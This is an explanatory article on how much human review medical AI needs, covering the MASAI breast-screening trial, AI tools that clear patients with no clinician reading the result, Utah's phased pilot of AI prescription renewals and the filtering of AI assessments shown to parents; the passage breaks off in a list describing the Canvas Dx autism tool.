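| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
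|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The gain in detection seems to have grown during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those rates imply that among the remaining 26,000 women, they found about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists grew used to the AI and trusted it more, but with numbers this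 small, the change could easily be due to chance.

Every mammogram in the MASAI trial still had at least one human reader. The trial tested a rule for how much review each woman gets, so it provides little evidence about what would happen with no review. Jessie Gommers, first author on the final results, says in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI.

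### Why "non-inferior" does not mean fewer missed cancers

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it.

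A non-inferiority trial is designed to rule out the possibility that a new method is much worse than the existing one. The MASAI researchers had set their limit at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading is non-inferior because the whole interval is below 1.20. The trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because that would require the whole interval to be below 1.

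At the trial's rate, about 176 of every 100,000 women given standard screening would have an interval cancer. With AI, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 114 to 208. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, more accurately says the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

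Sensitivity rose significantly with AI, mostly because screening found 76 more cancers and only partly because there were fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of all known cancers, including those that came to light afterwards. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80%) with AI and 262 of 355 (74%) without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

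But random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Finding 76 more cancers at screening led to only about 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, some may never have caused trouble, and chance could account for others.

The additional cancers found with AI included both low-grade and aggressive types. Both groups had three low-grade in situ cancers, which are slow-growing and confined to the milk ducts, so the AI did not add to the cancers that doctors most worry about treating needlessly. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 in the control group to 100 in the AI group. But radiologists with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. Kristina Lång, who led the research, says in *AI-mammography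 finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in that round.

### What the radiologists contributed

The radiologists often disagreed with the AI, mostly about the cases it flagged. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, although they had been told to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Recalling all 655 of these women automatically would have sent about 400 more for further tests and raised total recalls by more than a third. Some of the 400 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the trial's low false-alarm rate clearly depended on human readers.

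They also used information the AI did not have. In the AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let the AI clear mammograms alone would need another way to pick out women with symptoms, because the score depends only on the image.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, so that they would look harder for cancer when a mammogram's score was high and hesitate to recall a woman over a faint shadow when it was low. This deliberately uses the tendency behind automation bias, and it could backfire. In the small experiment, NHS screening readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. In MASAI, a woman with such a cancer might have had only one reader, who had just seen a low score.

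The non-inferior interval cancer rate suggests that this did little damage overall. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk cases, because the AI group had all three. Lång's team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists did on low-risk and high-risk images with and without seeing the scores.

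How a programme uses AI may matter as much as the software. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which cancer detection was only 4–5% higher with one reader plus AI than with two readers. MASAI used one brand of AI and one brand of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards, so results elsewhere could differ.

### From one reader to none

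Most of the readings that remained in MASAI were of mammograms that the AI scored as low risk. Roughly 70% of mammograms get scores of 1 to 7, so leaving those unread would have removed about 37,000 of the 61,248 readings.

In a Norwegian study, Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 30,724 past examinations that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that if radiologists had read only the examinations the AI rated as high risk, they would have had about 70% fewer examinations to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

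Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and two readers would find cancer in 500 of them, the rate in MASAI's control group. The AI would clear about 70,000 women, including 13 or 14 with a cancer the readers would have found. The programme would need about 140,000 fewer readings.

Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how well radiologists do with the other 30,000 mammograms. Two readers without AI missed about a quarter of the known cancers in MASAI. If AI support helped radiologists find even 3% more of them among the high-risk mammograms, the programme would find more cancers in total than before. A study of past examinations can't test this, because no radiologist worked under the new arrangement. The extra cancers would also be found in other women, which would not help the 13 or 14 who would get a false all-clear that they would not have had under the old system.

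The result also depends on the cut-off score for clearing patients without a professional. A programme that lets an AI do this should set the cut-off much lower than the score at which the AI would call a scan abnormal, and send the cases in between to a professional. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists a simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues that did this with the AI system Transpara. Examinations scoring up to 3 counted as normal without a reader, a cut-off chosen to clear about half of all examinations. When the researchers simulated the AI working entirely alone, it called an examination abnormal only if it scored 7.57 or higher.

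A cut-off that is safe in one place or year may not be safe in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. Counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the AI detected 54% and the first human reader 44%, although the AI's specificity was slightly lower. But when the researchers ran the AI in the background at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate the cut-off because the new data differed too much from the old. If the cut-off no longer fits the data, a programme like MASAI gives some women one reader when they should have two. A programme that leaves low scores unread would send women with cancer home without anyone having looked at their images.

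The next large British trial, EDITH, also keeps a human reader for everyone. It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites, with nearly 700,000 women expected to take part, according to Zhang. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the trial's entry in a public registry, lists three arms. In the first, two people read each mammogram. In the second, AI replaces the second reader, and in the third, AI first sorts the mammograms by risk. Even if the AI in the third arm rates the likelihood of cancer as low, one NHS expert still checks the images, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*.

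EDITH should show whether results like MASAI's hold in another country and with several brands of AI. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment to the trial but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Tests that can run without a reader

Outside mammography, some AI systems are already allowed to give a result that no professional checks. The earliest well-known case is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the eye taken in a primary care clinic and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images.

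The decision rested on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate centre decided who had the disease, using more detailed images than the AI had. Among the 819 patients in the main analysis, the AI flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87%, and cleared about 90% of those without it. The 25 patients it missed would have been told to come back in a year. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next test may still be in time if the patient comes back.

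Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended that tuberculosis programmes be allowed to use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and the WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Each country must choose its own cut-off for follow-up testing, because the best one depends on how common tuberculosis is and how many follow-up tests the programme can afford. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without the software, X-rays may go unread or not be taken.

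Hospital chest X-rays are harder because an AI has to rule out every important abnormality, not just one disease, before calling an X-ray normal. In 2022 ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, received the CE mark it needed to be sold in Europe. When Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial AI for this purpose on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, it flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones. At that level of caution, it could have correctly cleared only 28% of the normal ones, which was about 8% of all the X-rays because most of the patients had something abnormal on theirs.

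How much work AI-only operation saves depends on who has the test. More than 99% of women in breast screening have no cancer, and even a cautious cut-off can clear most of them. In a hospital where most X-rays are abnormal, a cautious cut-off leaves the radiologist with nearly as much to read as before.

DERM, the NHS's skin cancer tool, is the most visible example of professionals reviewing fewer AI results. At first, a dermatologist also had to read the images of every lesion that DERM called benign. NICE now asks for that second read only for patients with black or brown skin. Second reads of every benign result let hospitals count how often dermatologists disagreed with DERM. But doctors rarely remove a lesion that looks harmless, so when a dermatologist agreed with DERM that a lesion was benign, there was often no laboratory test to confirm it.

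### Why these tasks suit AI-only operation

| Test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye photographs | An eye specialist examines the patient | Another test in 12 months |
| Tuberculosis chest X-ray | A laboratory tests the patient's sputum | No further test in that round |
| Hospital chest X-ray | A radiologist reads the X-ray | The report goes out unread |
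| Skin lesion in the NHS | A dermatologist reviews the images | Discharge with written advice |

In all four, the only decision the AI makes alone is to clear people. A positive result leads to review by a professional or a better test, and nobody starts treatment because of the AI's answer. False positives take up time and cause worry, but the professional or further test can correct them, so a programme can choose a cautious cut-off that raises more false alarms but misses fewer cases. MASAI shows why this check matters, since the radiologists rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings.

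The questions are also narrow, apart from the one about normal chest X-rays. The AI for eye photographs checks for one disease in a standard set of images that clinic staff have learned to take. It can withhold a result if the photographs are poor. Ruth's AI had to consider any condition that could cause a rash, and it depended on her to mention the camping trip.

Researchers can also check the AI's answers in screening. A sputum test can show whether someone has tuberculosis, and more detailed images can show whether a patient has retinopathy, so a programme can estimate the AI's error rate before it removes the human reader. For much of the advice chatbots give, such as whether to see a doctor this week, physicians disagree about the right answer.

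These features make the error rate measurable and limit the harm from false positives. They don't help people with false negatives, who get no follow-up where someone might notice the mistake.

### When nobody checks a negative result

The harm from a false negative depends on when the patient is next examined. A diabetic patient should have another eye test within a year, and a woman in the Swedish programme should have another mammogram within about two years. A patient whom DERM discharges has no further test scheduled, so the main protection is written advice about when to come back, which is weak protection for someone who has just heard that the lesion is harmless.

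A negative result also covers only the disease that the AI checks for. Tuberculosis software may correctly report no sign of tuberculosis on an X-ray that shows a lung tumour, and an AI that checks for diabetic retinopathy may miss another eye disease. A human reader checking for the first disease might have noticed the second. Patients may not realise that the AI checked for only one disease if their letter says just that the result is normal.

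The accuracy of negative results can be misleading when a disease is rare. In the example based on the Norwegian study, the AI would clear 70,000 women and be wrong about 13 or 14 of them, so more than 99.98% of its negative results would be right. But a programme that cleared the same number of women at random would still be right 99.5% of the time. The share of cancers missed is more informative. It was 2.7% for the AI in the Norwegian study and would be 70% if the programme cleared women at random.

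Rare errors are also hard to find afterwards. If one in about 5,000 cleared mammograms contains a missed cancer, a radiologist who checked a random sample of 1,000 would most likely find none, even without overlooking any. The check would detect a serious breakdown, but not a doubling of the error rate. The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because they linked their records to a cancer registry and waited two years. A programme without a good registry would struggle to tell whether its AI had become less safe, and even a programme with one would find out late.

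AI can also add checks on negative results. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers used AI to identify women who had a negative mammogram but a high risk of breast cancer. Those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). A programme could use some of the time it saves on low-risk mammograms to give such women further tests.

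## How can review be withdrawn in stages? Utah's prescription renewals

A service can start with a doctor approving every AI decision, count the errors, and review fewer cases if there are few errors. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. The stakes differ from those in screening, where the AI only clears people, because the AI's approval of a renewal gives someone a drug.

In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, the company that offers the free chat and the $39 video visits. The renewal service started in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it in January. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company during the pilot, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees the results.

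### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose Martin, another invented patient, has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for six years and has no refills left. The AI may renew his prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days because a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The approved list has about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and leaves out controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the steps in an attachment called Schedule B:

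1. Martin creates a free account and proves his identity through an outside verification company.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks that the name on it is his. If it can't read the label, he gets an email address for technical support, not a doctor.
3. The AI looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor.
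4. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests he was due to have.
5. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the case.

The AI must also escalate if Martin's answers conflict, if he may have a complication from the drug, or if his case exceeds a preset complexity threshold, which Schedule B doesn't define. Martin can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can also send it to a Doctronic doctor.

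The main weakness is that Surescripts shows which drugs Martin collected but not what his doctors concluded. If a hospital doctor stopped his lisinopril last week because of a kidney problem, the old prescription may still look active, and the AI would have no information about the change unless Martin mentioned it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this problem but recommends against requiring access to full medical records for renewal, because that would exclude many people without a regular doctor. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if they declined.

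One of several reasons the office gives for this is that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient, and Utah pharmacists can dispense some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The comparison is partly fair, but the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and that records matter most for long-term conditions, which are what this pilot covers.

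Its other reasons are weaker. It argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, but the list includes blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same memo calls for laboratory results before Doctronic renews them. It also relies on the doctor who reviews every renewal in phase one, but that doctor works from the information the AI gathered, and the plan is to end the review.

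Under the memo, patients on blood thinners should be asked about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and interacting drugs before every renewal, and any "yes" should go to a doctor. The state has since removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

### What the 250 cases count

Schedule B reduces review in three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every AI decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
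- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

In phase three, doctors review at most one in ten renewals, plus any that the AI, the patient or the pharmacist escalates.

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each class of drug, but Schedule B specifies 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

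The new rule is a considerable improvement. Under a total of 250 checks for all drugs, if 2% of requests were for blood thinners, the AI could start renewing them on its own after doctors had checked only about five. Under the new rule, doctors would first have to check 250 blood thinner requests.

Schedule B lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. The office can refuse to let the pilot advance, but an outsider can't tell from the agreement how bad the results would have to be for it to refuse.

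### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

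The AI escalated the other 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these escalations and called 31% overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* adds that the AI's reasons for escalating included complications and the need for new blood tests.

The results give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. 91% of 50 recommendations would be much weaker evidence than 91% of 5,000. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. They may have judged the cases fairly, but the company has an interest in moving to the next phase.

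It helps to convert the percentages into 1,000 imagined requests:

| | First doctor would renew | First doctor would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates (280) | 87 | 193 |

This assumes that doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in the cases they called overly cautious. On that assumption, the AI and the first doctor agree in 848 of the 1,000 cases. A program that approved every request without reading it would agree with the doctor in 742. The AI therefore picks out many of the cases that need a doctor, but the 91% looks less impressive compared with that baseline.

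The 97% figure calls for even more caution because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not accepted, which could raise the figure but not lower it. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. A fairer measure would have two doctors judge the same cases independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

### What agreement measures

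*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. One doctor may want a new blood test before renewing Martin's lisinopril, while another is happy with last year's. An AI that agreed with one doctor would disagree with the other, so no improvement could bring its agreement rate to 100%.

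But agreement doesn't prove that the AI is safe either. Two doctors can make the same mistake, and automation bias can raise the agreement rate. Most importantly, the doctors in the pilot judged whether renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. If Martin's AI has no record that the hospital stopped his lisinopril, the doctor may agree with the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it. A high agreement rate can therefore hide the omission problem.

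After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that no one had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. This is reassuring about phase one, when a doctor had to authorise every prescription. But the lack of incidents reflects the AI and a doctor working together, and phase two removes the doctor's check before release.

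Outside security testers also found potential weaknesses when people tried to misuse the system, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to ordinary users.

### How much can 250 cases show?

Suppose doctors carefully review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. As with AMIE's 100 conversations without a stop, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05, the same one-in-20 standard as for AMIE, gives an upper limit of roughly

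r = 3/n

This is called the rule of three. For 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, an AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make 1,200 serious errors. If phase two also had no serious errors, the combined 1,250 cases would lower the limit to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. To get the limit below one in 10,000, doctors would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

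The rule also shows why it matters to count each group of drugs separately. Five clean renewals of blood thinners would rule out only error rates above about 45%. (The exact formula is better than 3/n for numbers this small.)

All of this assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share c of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × c). Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics kept 42% of the AI's harmful recommendations out of the record. At that rate, finding no serious errors in 250 cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9%. The cases must also resemble later ones. If early users are mostly healthy people with one prescription, the result is weak evidence of safety for an 80-year-old with nine.

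The same goes for changes to the AI. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations doctors thought were too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but the retuned AI would approve cases that the earlier version sent to a doctor, so the earlier version's clean record wouldn't cover them. The state seems to appreciate the risk. Its office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget, and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

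### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and interactions and may adjust the dose. Patients who keep renewing without these checks, they said, can stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

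The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks about the things the board listed. Its main argument is that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor still approved every renewal.

That is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but not to the board's main worry, which was renewals without a doctor. A safeguard that the state plans to remove can't make those renewals safe. The state's better argument is that it can refuse to move to the next phase, though how much this protects patients depends on what evidence the state asks for.

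The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on this in a letter to the board in June, arguing that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any move to autonomous renewals, including evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems. This objection is more precise than the board's, and the first results do little to resolve it. However, the college doesn't compare the AI with a rushed doctor approving a queue of requests, or with a patient running out of tablets. If ordinary renewals also miss important problems, an imperfect AI could still be an improvement. The pilot has no comparison group, so its agreement rates can't show whether it is.

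Patients could also miss check-ups, even if the AI made no mistakes. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. Even if Martin's renewal were correct, he might miss the visit at which a doctor would have found his diabetes. The agreement limits this risk by capping how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a clinician.

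In March, the same commentary criticized the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one and formed a joint working group with the board. Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension is up to the state. If Doctronic didn't advance before then, the first year produced no evidence about renewals without prior review.

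### Later pilots

Utah has since approved other companies, with different numbers of cases:

| | Doctor reviews before release | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
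| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Weekly reviews of a sample |

Legion Health's AI renews maintenance drugs such as antidepressants. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates the company's agreement with Utah to mid-March 2026. The AI must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Legion's sets a minimum rate of agreement between doctors and the AI for each phase: more than 98% in the first and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

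A clear pass mark makes it harder to advance on weak results, but this one allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. If two doctors reviewing the same requests would disagree more often than that, an AI as good as either of them would probably fail. Legion could still pass by limiting the AI to very simple cases, which would be sensible, or because its reviewers approved almost everything, which would make the review nominal. The agreement rate wouldn't show which had happened, so the state would need to check the reviewers as well as the AI.

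Nolla Health, which makes the acne app mentioned earlier, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. The app costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage in which a doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, while Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes approval by two independent doctors for pilots of this kind. Before these pilots advance, the office also requires at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI missed a reason to stop, such as pregnancy or severe acne.

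If 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. That would be far too high for blood thinners. It is easier to accept for acne, because the AI can choose only from preapproved creams and gels, and most bad reactions to these are mild and reversible. The smaller first stage makes sense if the state is matching the amount of evidence to the possible harm, though it gives little protection against a rare but serious misdiagnosis.

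Two more pilots had not begun by early October. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. The state was considering about 40 other proposals, according to its slides for the board.

Utah also requires Nolla and Expect Fitness to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every case. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on someone connecting the harm to the AI's decision. A patient whose skin burns after using a new cream will probably make that connection, but one whose kidneys slowly get worse on a drug that an AI keeps renewing may not. A similar rule would therefore protect renewal patients less unless they also had regular blood tests.

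## Should parents see AI assessments of their child without a specialist?

A parent who reads that an AI has rated their child's development as poor can't easily forget it, and may wait more than a year for a specialist's opinion. The case for having a specialist review the AI's assessment before parents see it is strongest for labels and diagnoses, and weaker for advice on how to play with a child. There is little direct evidence either way, because studies so far have not compared how families fare with and without specialist review.

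### What a developmental assessment involves

In a developmental assessment, a specialist talks to the parents, goes through the child's history and watches the child to work out whether the child communicates, plays, moves and learns much like other children of the same age. Salomon (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, notes that a standard parent interview for autism takes two hours or more, and a standard observation of the child takes at least another hour.

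No laboratory test can confirm autism the way a biopsy can confirm cancer. The diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent a child's traits are and how much they affect daily life, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), which covers England. Children also change quickly. A two-year-old who doesn't speak may be autistic, have a language disorder or be late to talk, and the signs may be different in six months.

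Much of the evidence needed to assess a child is in how they behave at home. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) point out that a child may behave differently in a short clinic visit than at home, or may react to the unfamiliar room. Home videos help, although the parent chooses what to film.

A diagnosis can affect a child for years. According to the English review, it can explain the child's difficulties and bring practical support. But an inaccurate diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment or hide another condition, and even an accurate one can harm the child if people come to define them by it.

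### Five families and three speech-language pathologists

In *More Than 1v1* (Shi and Choo, 2026), specialists read an AI's analyses of young children before parents were given a version. Five families with a child under three filmed everyday interactions at home, such as play. For each recording, a multimodal language model, which can process video as well as text, first described what the parent and child did, what sounds they made and where they looked. It then judged the quality of the interaction in each segment and gave a short reason.

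Three speech-language pathologists, who treat problems with speech and communication, reviewed these analyses. Each had worked with children for seven to nine years. They thought aloud while using the system, filled in a questionnaire and gave interviews before and after. They found the format familiar because, like their own notes, it separated what happened from what it might mean. But they distinguished the analyses from clinical judgement because the AI didn't know the child's history, development over time or the therapist's goals.

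They worried most about the labels. The specialists' version put interactions into categories such as "Poor", which they thought could distress parents or mislead them if nobody explained it. They set three rules for the parents' version:

1. Soften the judgemental tone.
2. Remove category labels such as "Poor".
3. Turn therapy goals into suggestions for everyday life.

The researchers built these rules into the AI's instructions and had it draw its suggestions from practitioners' guides for parents. When the families tried it, they found some of its advice accurate but "textbook-like". They wanted advice that suited their child's temperament, stage of development and mood, and the family's routines. For example, a suggestion to name things at bath time is little use to a parent whose child screams in the bath. The parents asked for more flexibility within the specialists' rules, not for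 the rules to be dropped.

The study was exploratory and included only five families and three specialists, so it can reveal problems but not show how common they are. It also did not compare outcomes with and without a specialist. The specialists predicted that a word like "Poor" would do harm, but the researchers did not observe this because the parents tried only the softened version.

The arrangement also gives less protection than it may seem to. The specialists had seen the analyses of these families' videos, but an app could apply their three rules to thousands of videos that no specialist had seen. The AI would then be operating alone, and if it misread a video, the rules would soften the wording of the mistake without correcting it.

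### Showing the label or softening it

The specialists' prediction is plausible. A label of "poor" describes the parent's interaction with the child, and Shi and Choo warn that parents may take it as a verdict on how they care for their child. They also expect scores and timelines to make parents trust the output too much, a form of automation bias. Parents may then treat a rating based on a few minutes of video as a test result, and if the rating is wrong, they have no quick test to disprove it.

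An invented example illustrates the case against softening. Leila films her two-year-old son, Sami, playing with his toy trains. In ten minutes, he never looks up when she points at something or calls his name. The version for specialists rates the interaction "Poor". The version for parents tells Leila that Sami enjoys his trains and suggests she sit opposite him and name each one. Nothing in it is false, but Leila may conclude that all is well and wait for his next routine check-up.

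Shi and Choo acknowledge that too much softening could obscure an important concern and delay help. Salomon cites a trial suggesting that treatment for autistic toddlers works less well if it starts at 27 months instead of 18, so even a delay of less than a year may matter. Shi and Choo also raise the problem of paternalism, since specialists may withhold something that the parents consider relevant. Leila has a strong claim to know what the AI concluded about her son, especially as she has to decide whether to ask for an assessment.

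Separating the wording from the next step removes much of this conflict. Leila's summary could say that Sami didn't look up when she pointed or called, that this can have many causes, and that she should ask his doctor about a hearing test and a speech assessment. This would tell her more than the word "Poor" does, without using it. None of the three rules that Shi and Choo list covers when the AI must advise parents to seek an assessment. Such a rule probably matters more to a child like Sami than the tone does.

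Some of the conflict would remain. The advice to see a doctor will worry Leila however gently the AI puts it, and if Sami was only tired that day, she will have worried for nothing. A specialist who phoned her could ask about that before saying anything alarming.

### Making the filter visible

Shi and Choo propose, but didn't test, a compromise in which parents can see how specialists have filtered the output and can challenge it. For Leila, this might mean that each summary carries a note saying that it leaves out ratings meant for specialists, and that she can ask to see them or discuss them with someone.

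The note would have to appear on every summary, because parents could infer a bad rating if it appeared only when the AI had removed one. Even a standard note could mislead Leila, who might take a missing rating as good or bad news, much as some clinicians seem to have read meaning into withheld predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

A parent who challenges the summary also needs someone to answer her. If Leila can reveal the rating with one tap, she may read "Poor" at eleven at night with nobody to explain it, and the filter will only have delayed the problem. Her right to challenge the summary does little for her if she must wait a year for a specialist. The compromise works best where a specialist can phone her within a few days. That call could also improve the assessment, because Leila might mention that Sami had an ear infection when she filmed him.

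A visible filter addresses secrecy better than delay. It still seems preferable to a hidden one, which gives parents no reason to ask what is missing. We can mostly only guess how parents would use it. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*, reviewed 53 studies of language models in family education and found limited evidence on how families negotiate authority and rules.

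### Canvas Dx and other autism tools

The AI tools already on the market for diagnosing autism give their results to a clinician, which is a more cautious approach. Canvas Dx, from the American company Cognoa, is available only on prescription, so Leila could not order it herself. The FDA (2025), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared it to help healthcare providers assess children aged 18 to 72 months when someone is concerned about their development, but not as a stand-alone test. The results go to the physician, according to *Canvas Dx*, the device's entry in the US government database AccessGUDID.

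An assessment has four steps:

1. The parent answers about 20 multiple-choice questions in a phone app.
2. The parent uploads two short home videos, and trained analysts answer a set of questions about the child's behaviour in them.
3. The clinician sees the child and answers 13 to 15 more questions.
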